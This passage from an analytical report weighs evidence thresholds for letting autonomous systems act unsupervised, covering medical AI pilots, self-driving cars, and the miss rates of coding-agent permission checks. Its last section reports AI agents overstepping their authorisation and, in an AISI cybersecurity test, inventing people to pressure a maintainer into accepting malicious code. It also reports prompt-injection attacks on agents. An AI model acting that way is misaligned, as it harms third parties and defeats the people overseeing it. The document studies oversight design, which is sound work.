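Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and AI support did not increase false alarms. In interim results, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial's main measure, however, was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some of these are tumours that radiologists missed, so this measure was the closest the trial came to counting harmful errors. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, or 12% fewer. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

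The trial tested only for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The margin was 20%, and the upper end of the interval was 18%, just inside it. This is also an upper-bound rule, but its threshold is set relative to current practice instead of at a fixed error rate. An advantage is that nobody has to say how many missed cancers are acceptable in absolute terms.

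Setting the margin still involves a value judgment. In a group of 53,000 women, a 20% increase in interval cancers would affect about 19 more women. Double reading for that group would take about 106,000 readings, and AI support would save roughly 47,000 of them. A health service that accepted a result right at the margin would be accepting about one more interval cancer for every 2,500 readings saved, which makes the margin look generous. But a planner using expected values wouldn't face this trade, because the best estimates were that AI support reduced both interval cancers and workload.

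### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has gone further towards letting an AI act alone. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

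The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals by an AI. For the first 250 patients, doctors check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors check every one afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a doctor.

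In September 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, with a similar structure but smaller numbers. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will check prescriptions for 100 patients before issue and for another 500 afterwards, then a weekly sample. If doctors found no harmful prescription at all, the rule of three would give these bounds, counting one prescription per patient:

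| Pilot | Patients checked | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals, before the AI acts alone | 250 | 1.2% |
| Renewals, after full checking ends | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Acne, before the AI acts alone | 100 | 3% |
| Acne, after full checking ends | 600 | 0.5% |

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the harm. If a doctor's check cost $5 and caught every harmful renewal (illustrative figures), skipping the check at that error rate would be justified only when the average harmful renewal cost less than about $420. That is believable for acne creams, and the smaller acne pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, for which a mistake could cost far more.

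The original 250 also covered all 191 drugs on the list together, little more than one patient per drug, so an AI that handled blood thinners badly could easily have passed. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. The office has also removed two drugs from the list. It says its general policy is to demand more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which also follows from the break-even formula.

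Counting prescriptions instead of patients slightly weakens the evidence. Doctronic says many patients return for a second or third renewal, and renewals for the same person are not independent tests.

The first results show how hard it is to count errors in this setting. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overly cautious in 31% of them.

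Neither doctor approved the remaining 3% of recommended renewals. At that rate, a group of 250 would include about eight disputed renewals, and the upper bound on the dispute rate would be nearly 6%. But a dispute, such as a request for a blood test, doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was harmful. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most.

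The rate of harm could also be higher than the disagreements suggest. Doctronic's own doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI didn't ask, the reviewer would probably miss the problem too. The AI's errors and the reviewers' errors are therefore correlated, so m could be high in just the cases that matter. Utah has recognised the issue. The office weighed requiring access to patients' electronic health records in a *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides it showed the state medical board, lists better record requirements and an independent evaluation among the changes to the pilot.

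According to the same slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that the AI is about as competent as a doctor on ordinary cases, but it also means that agreement is too imprecise a measure to support a low upper bound on the rate of harm. If two competent doctors disagree on 9% of renewals, even a perfect AI would score about 91%, and nobody could tell from such a score whether an AI harms one patient in 100 or one in 1,000.

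Utah's scheme therefore has the general form of an upper-bound rule, but the measured quantity and the threshold are both somewhat vague. The agreement uses the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but doesn't specify a number. The office says that clinical AI tools ordinarily have to reach a numerical agreement rate, and that missing a benchmark stops them from advancing. Publishing the number before the results arrive would make it harder to fit the standard to the data.

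The share of cases checked in the second phase also needs to be clear. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to check them all. Among 1,000 patients, finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.3% with full checking but only below 3% with a 10% sample.

Utah has been more cautious in practice than the original 250 suggests. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This remained true seven months after the launch, so the AI had not yet acted unsupervised. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the office as saying that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce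 it.

The American College of Physicians objects to any AI approving renewals without a doctor's review at the time. It argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Even a renewal that is correct by every benchmark can miss that chance, so the pilot's error counts would leave out this harm. They would also leave out the harm to patients who go without their medicine because they can't get a renewal. A full expected-value calculation would need to include both harms.

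Doctronic has not had to run anything like the IDx-DR trial. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA review. How much evidence an AI needs before it acts alone may thus depend on which regulator takes charge, as well as on how dangerous its mistakes are.

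### Fixed tasks and frozen software

These practices suit an AI with one narrow job. IDx-DR looks at one kind of photograph and answers one question, so its results for 900 patients are good evidence of how it will perform on the next patient at a similar clinic. A general-purpose agent might do tasks as different as editing a spreadsheet and changing a company's network settings. A deployer could copy Utah and require 250 error-free actions in each group, but would first have to decide how to group the actions, and new kinds would keep appearing.

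Medical trials can also check who was right. A reading centre can grade the eye that the AI examined, and a cancer that radiologists missed often becomes apparent before the next screening. Utah's doctors can check their judgments only against one another's, so their position is closer to that of someone reviewing an agent's work.

Finally, a trial measures only the version of the software that was tested. In TechTarget's report, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that a vendor may change an AI tool substantially after a customer adopts it, with much less scrutiny than at the start. This could happen in the Utah pilot. Doctronic proposes to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of the AI's referrals too cautious. Such tuning would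 let the AI act alone more often, based on reviews of a more cautious version.

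## How self-driving car testing and approval handle uncertain error rates

A self-driving car under test is much like an AI agent with a human reviewer. The software drives while a trained person behind the wheel watches and takes over when something looks wrong. The developer eventually has to decide whether the car can drive without that person. A trial the size of IDx-DR's, which had 900 patients, would not help with that decision, because serious crashes are far too rare and the developer keeps changing the software.

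### Counting takeovers

A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or a human takes it. For years, companies testing in California had to report their disengagements annually. The state counted a takeover if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles released in February covered more than 9 million miles (California DMV, 2026).

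Disengagements per mile are an unreliable measure of a car's error rate because they depend heavily on how cautious the test drivers are. Suppose two companies test cars that would each crash twice in 100,000 miles if left alone. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times over that distance. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 10 times. The second company appears ten times safer, although its drivers are more likely to react too late.

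Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that measuring safety by disengagements per mile is wrong and potentially dangerous. This metric gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of crashes. They add that drivers may trust a better system more and pay less attention, so the miss rate m could rise as the error rate p falls.

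The disengagement figures of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were impressive and may have been accurate, but they were poor evidence of how its cars would behave after hitting someone. The Robot Report quotes Cruise's 2020 figures as one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles over the whole year and none in the last three months. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits and never regained them.

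California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report total mileage, crashes and three other kinds of event:

- takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably
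- hard braking on faster roads, during testing only
- immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it

This is an improvement because hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves a company little room to decide what counts. Takeovers still involve judgment. If the software misreads a junction with high confidence and the driver intervenes, it isn't obvious whether anything malfunctioned.

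The new rules also set minimum test mileages. An ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 miles without one before commercial use. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules don't change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

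Even if a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its crash rate at 60 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The mileage requirement can therefore catch a very bad car, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. California relies on a safety case for that, meaning a structured argument that the car is safe enough. The company has to describe how its evidence supports the argument but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence.

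### What would have happened without the takeover

Nobody observes what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, so its crash rate without a driver is only partially identified, like the error rate of an agent when some of its actions go unchecked. Cruise's 2020 figure amounts to 35 disengagements per million miles. Without a driver, the car would have had 0 to 35 more injury crashes per million miles than it had with one, depending on how many of those disengagements prevented an injury crash. The human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, so Cruise's car would have been worse than a human driver if more than about a fifth of the disengagements had prevented one.

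Developers use simulation to narrow this range. They take the car's recordings up to the moment of the takeover, let the software keep driving in a simulated copy of the scene, and model how the other road users would have reacted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied this method to about 6 million miles of Waymo's driving in Arizona. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 29 that would have occurred without a takeover, more than 60% of the total.

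The result depends on how the simulated road users behave. If they brake faster than real people would, the simulation will turn some crashes into near misses. The developer usually builds the simulator, so an outsider needs a way to check it against real events.

Simulation can also test the software on past crashes involving human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, but past human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

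Zhao and colleagues looked for a trend in 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months of testing. They predicted the median distance to the next disengagement using several models from software engineering, which assume that developers try to fix each fault after it causes a failure. The predictions differed, and most models consistently overestimated or underestimated the distance. They then corrected each model using its past errors, which brought the predictions closer together. Their best estimate for the end of the 51 months was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

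They recommend using models that forecast a car's improvement to plan tests, but not to decide whether the car is safe. The latest software update could make the car much worse, and the models would still predict improvement until the next failure.

### The 275 million miles

Deaths are a much better measure of harm than disengagements, but they are extremely rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a car's death rate falls to that level after 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles without a death, or about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve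 and a half years to cover that distance.

The same calculation for less severe outcomes, using Waymo's human benchmarks, gives much more manageable distances:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
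| Death (US average, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Showing that a car is slightly safer than a human driver takes far longer. After n miles, the standard error of an estimated death rate p is about √(p/n). For 95% confidence, the estimate has to be 1.645 standard errors below the human rate, p_human, which requires

n ≈ 1.645² × p / (p_human − p)²

For a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate, this gives about 5 billion miles, the figure Zhao and colleagues attribute to RAND. After that many miles, the car would still pass only about half the time, because its estimated death rate is as likely to be above its true rate as below it. It would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

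A developer with good evidence from other sources may need fewer test miles. Using conservative Bayesian inference, Zhao and colleagues reduce the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The requirement rises to 476 million miles if the assessor is only 10% confident.

### The cost of waiting for a safer car

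Demanding this much proof also leads to deaths, because human drivers keep having fatal crashes while developers collect the evidence. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They estimated road deaths under each policy in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in, for example, how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them.

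Over the first 15 years or so, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over the longer term, waiting never saved lives in any of them, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The short-term result is close to a minimax-regret argument. Early deployment occasionally does somewhat worse than waiting, but waiting can do far worse, so early deployment has the smaller maximum regret. The long-term result is stronger. Early deployment does at least as well as waiting in every future considered, so anyone who accepted that list of futures would have no reason to wait under any of the three rules.

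But the policy assumes that regulators know when a car is 10% safer. By the formula above, proving this from deaths alone would take about 22 billion miles. A regulator in 2017 could only have approved a car without knowing whether it was 10% safer or more dangerous.

The regret argument can still hold despite this objection if somebody monitors the results. Over 22 billion miles, cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers would cause about 24 extra deaths. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so if cars that were 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 400 lives a year. Deploying too early would therefore do much less harm than waiting several years, provided that regulators notice the mistake and can take the cars off the road.

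This comparison leaves out the public's reaction. A year after the dragging accident, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise. If one bad company turned people against all self-driving cars, early deployment could delay the safer ones. The argument for early deployment is therefore weaker for a company's first driverless cars than for expanding a fleet with a good record.

### Waymo's crash record

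Regulators can now use real driving data instead of relying on hypothetical futures. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

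| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%. Rear-end collisions fell by 48%, the smallest significant reduction, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

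The comparison group is all drivers of ordinary passenger vehicles on similar streets, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without the correction Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

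The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo's cars, those drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely, though not impossible on the easiest roads.

Other researchers have found large reductions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was an exception, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026)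 compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can't measure how often the cars crash, but its results fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

The data don't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The cars have driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, two people have died in crashes that self-driving companies have reported to the federal road safety agency since 2021. If both deaths involved Waymo's cars, the 95% upper bound on the cars' death rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the 2013 human average. Waymo would need a total of about 578 million miles, with no further deaths, to bring that bound down to the human average.

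A fairer comparison with human drivers might require fewer test miles. RAND's rate counts deaths per mile driven, whereas Waymo counts how often one of its cars is involved in a crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. By Waymo's measure, the human rate for fatal crashes is higher than RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles and therefore easier to beat.

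Serious injuries and deaths usually have similar causes, so a Bayesian who saw a 95% reduction in the combined category would probably expect deaths to have fallen too. But with only three such crashes, a regulator who wanted separate proof for deaths would have to keep waiting. Waiting for that proof before allowing driverless cars would have been a mistake in this case, because by Waymo's estimate it would have meant 841 more injury crashes.

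### Three standards for "safe enough"

Governments and companies use several standards for approval, and these lead to different decision rules.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the standard of a positive risk balance, which means that self-driving cars must reduce total harm compared with human driving. This is essentially the expected-value rule, since a car may cause some new kinds of crash if it prevents enough of the old ones. The standard does not specify how confident the regulator must be that harm will fall. A regulator who requires only the best estimate of a car's crash rate to be below the human rate would approve the car much sooner than one who requires the upper bound to be below it.

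The "absence of unreasonable risk" criterion comes from the engineering standards for car safety, and Waymo uses it in its safety case. Engineers look for particular hazards and judge whether the remaining risk of each is acceptable. This is closer to an expected-value rule with a cap on the risk from each hazard, because a large reduction in ordinary crashes wouldn't excuse a car that sometimes failed to see children. The weakness is that somebody has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

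The broader standard can also cover harm that crash rates leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a fault shared by many copies of a system can stop hundreds of cars and block fire engines across a city. California's new immobilization reports must state whether several cars from the same company stopped at once.

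Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. If regulators demand statistical proof, the standard becomes an upper-bound rule with a threshold below the average human crash rate. Nobody knows that threshold precisely, for the same reason Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs, but a new company with a car only slightly safer than average would fail.

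None of these standards is the worst-case rule, also called Wald's rule. A regulator who applied that rule to crash losses would keep the safety driver no matter how good the test results were.

California has also made its sanctions more gradual. Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. The DMV did not yet have these powers in August 2023, when it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet after a series of incidents. This was the kind of compromise that minimax regret recommends, and it halved the public's exposure to the cars less than two months before the dragging accident.

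### Removing the person from the car

Waymo removes its human specialists in stages. In each new city, a specialist first sits behind the wheel, then employees ride with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally the public can ride. In July 2026, Waymo was about to start driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, initially for employees, while still testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with specialists present. So Waymo doesn't automatically remove the specialist from one city or vehicle because of a good record in another.

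Waymo decides whether to remove safety drivers mainly by reviewing each software release against published acceptance criteria. It then uses crash data to check whether that process worked. This makes sense because the 271 million miles in its crash record combine many versions of the software, and a new version has no driverless miles. But Waymo judges its own releases, and the strongest reason for outsiders to trust its judgment is that the cars it approved have had so few serious crashes.

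Tesla has relied instead on published safety reports that compare crashes in customers' cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with crashes in other cars. The driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so these figures measure the software and the driver together. In the model used here, that is closer to mp than to p.

Suppose a supervised fleet has one serious crash every 5 million miles (an illustrative figure). If drivers prevent 90% of the software's potential crashes, the same cars would crash every 500,000 miles without them. If drivers prevent 99%, the cars would crash every 50,000 miles. Billions of supervised miles would give a very precise estimate of the supervised crash rate, mp, but the developer still couldn't calculate the unsupervised rate, p, without knowing m, the share of crashes that drivers fail to prevent. Tesla also counts crashes that happen within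 five seconds of the system switching off, so a last-second takeover doesn't hide a crash, but this doesn't show how many crashes drivers prevented.

In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in some of its Austin robotaxis. This gradual start limited the possible harm and let the company collect driverless data. But Tesla had not yet published a safety case or a driverless crash rate comparable to Waymo's. Outsiders therefore had much less evidence that Tesla's cars were ready than they had for Waymo's, even if both were equally safe.

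## Applying the rules to frontier-model agents

Tesla's crash figures don't show how many crashes its drivers prevent, but some of the equivalent figures now exist for coding agents. Anthropic has measured how often people and an automatic check miss dangerous commands, and several research groups have measured how often agents act without authorisation.

### What people and automatic checks miss

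To test auto mode, the automatic check that became Claude Code's default in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed the same.

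The miss rate, m, was 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them, which may have made them less careful. The experiment doesn't show how an engineer would treat a command that could delete the company's own database. Anthropic, which sells the product, also designed the study.

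Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded them. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, serious harm would have been equally common in both modes if the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions.

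The check did worse on agents' real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that someone noticed, so it may leave out the subtlest ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

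These figures are compatible, because a check can be good at spotting obviously dangerous commands but bad at judging what a vague request permits. A deployer who doesn't know which kind of error its agent will make should assume m could be anywhere from 11% to 81%.

Tests with attackers give limited evidence about how much the check helps, because the models resisted nearly all attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the check switched off.

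Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although the tests covered only Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. A gap in auto mode's check would now affect a very large number of agents.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases of agents overstepping into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the answer, but also posts some of the user's private code there. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and the software around it, and letting models reason for longer made almost no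 difference.

Other tests give similar figures. *SNARE* (2026) reports that agents overstepped on 19.51% of ordinary coding tasks across 10,000 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 0.2% to 27.7% in about 7,500 runs.

These rates are per task, whereas p is the rate of harm per action. About 63% of the overstepping in Zhang and colleagues' runs happened in tasks where it would do direct harm, so roughly 12% of runs included a harmful action. If each run contained 20 actions, the rate was about 0.65% per action. Ordinary work should have a lower rate, because the researchers chose situations that tempt agents to overstep. However, they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. A range of 0.05% to 1% is therefore reasonable for p, but these tests don't narrow it.

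One way to lower p may be to tell the agent its limits. When Qu and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that said what Claude Code was allowed to do, its rate of overstepping rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They see stating the limits as a problem for measurement, since an agent that is told them no longer has to work them out. For a deployer, the result is also a reason to write the limits down, which takes very little effort.

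The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. The rate was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Changing an agent's autonomy level can therefore change its error rate, so a deployer can't assume that a rate measured under one setting will hold under another. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. This difference may be partly because agents consult the user on different kinds of task.

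The most alarming case comes from a cybersecurity challenge that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

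AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. It is still a warning about H, because most potential victims had nothing to do with the test.

### When a harmful action costs $1,000

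Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000 and p lies between 0.05% and 1%. (Dollar figures here and below are illustrative.) The deployer can let actions run unchecked, pay $2 for approval from a person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, or run a 5-cent automatic check that misses between 11% and 81% of harmful actions. An action that passes only the automatic check still counts as unsupervised.

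| Option | Cost per action at p = 0.05% | Cost per action at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.50 | $10 |
| Inattentive approval | $2.43 | $10.64 |
| Automatic check missing 11% | $0.105 | $1.15 |
| Automatic check missing 81% | $0.455 | $8.15 |

The check gives the lowest loss at every error rate and miss rate in these ranges, so it is the best option under all three rules. The deployer doesn't need to settle the arguments about priors and regret.

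The check saves the least, only 4.5 cents compared with no review, when errors are rare and it misses 81% of them. The table leaves out false alarms, but on 10,000 real actions by its employees, Anthropic found that the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. A false alarm would have to cost more than about $11 to wipe out even that saving, and the agent usually just tries another approach when it is blocked.

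Inattentive approval is worse than no review throughout the range, because it breaks even only at an error rate of 2 / (0.136 × 1,000), or about 1.5%. Earlier examples assumed that $2 paid for a perfect reviewer, who would cost less than the check if errors were common and the check missed most of them. The check is certain to beat $2 reviewers only if the reviewers miss more than about 62% of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers missed well over that share, but a deployer's own staff might not.

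### When a harmful action costs $100,000

When more is at stake, the deployer might pay $10 for a careful review, perhaps five minutes of an engineer's full attention. Suppose this review misses 10% of harmful actions.

| Option | Cost per action at p = 0.05% | Cost per action at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | $15 | $110 |
| Automatic check missing 11% | $5.55 | $110.05 |
| Automatic check missing 81% | $40.55 | $810.05 |

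Leaving actions alone costs between $50 and $1,000, always more than the check. The choice is between the check and careful review, and here the rules disagree:

- The worst-case rule chooses careful review, because its highest cost is $110 and the check's is $810.05.
- Minimax regret compares the most that each option could save. Careful review could save $700.05 and the check could save $9.45, so the check gets 9.45/709.50 of the actions, or about 1.3%.
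- The expected-value rule needs a mean for p. At 0.2%, careful review costs $30 and the check costs 5 cents plus $200 times its expected miss rate. The deployer picks the check only if it expects a miss rate below about 15%.

Anthropic's miss rates for planted commands (11%) and for agents' real mistakes (17%) fall on either side of that line. The check costs $22.05 at 11% and $34.05 at 17%. The 17% figure looks like the better guide because it comes from real mistakes. Even a deployer who mostly believes the 11% figure should choose careful review if it sees more than about a 6% chance that its tasks are ambiguous enough for the check to miss 81% of mistakes. So the expected-value and worst-case rules will often lead to the same choice here. The threshold depends on p, though. It is about 30% if the mean error rate is 0.05%, and 11% if the mean is 1%.

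The minimax-regret split is hard to defend. Out of 10,000 actions, 133 would get only the automatic check. That saves at most about $1,260, but if errors are common and the check is poor, about one of the 133 will do $100,000 of harm.

A better plan is to run the check first and then have a person review whatever it allows. This adds only 5 cents to the cost of careful review. If the check misses 17% and its misses are unrelated to the reviewers', the two together miss 1.7%, and the expected cost at p = 0.2% falls from $30 to $13.45. The worst-case rule, taken literally, rejects this plan because if the check catches nothing that the reviewers would have missed, the highest cost rises from $110 to $110.05. Savage complained about results like this, which give up a likely saving of over $16 to avoid losing 5 cents.

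With the check in place and p = 0.2%, a careful $10 review pays for itself if it stops another 5% of all harmful actions. Reviewers must therefore catch about 29% of the check's misses if it misses 17% of harmful actions, or about 45% if it misses 11%. Anthropic's inattentive testers caught 5%. A deployer could measure its careful reviewers' catch rate by planting commands that the check is known to miss and counting how many they stop.

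### Reviewers who become less careful

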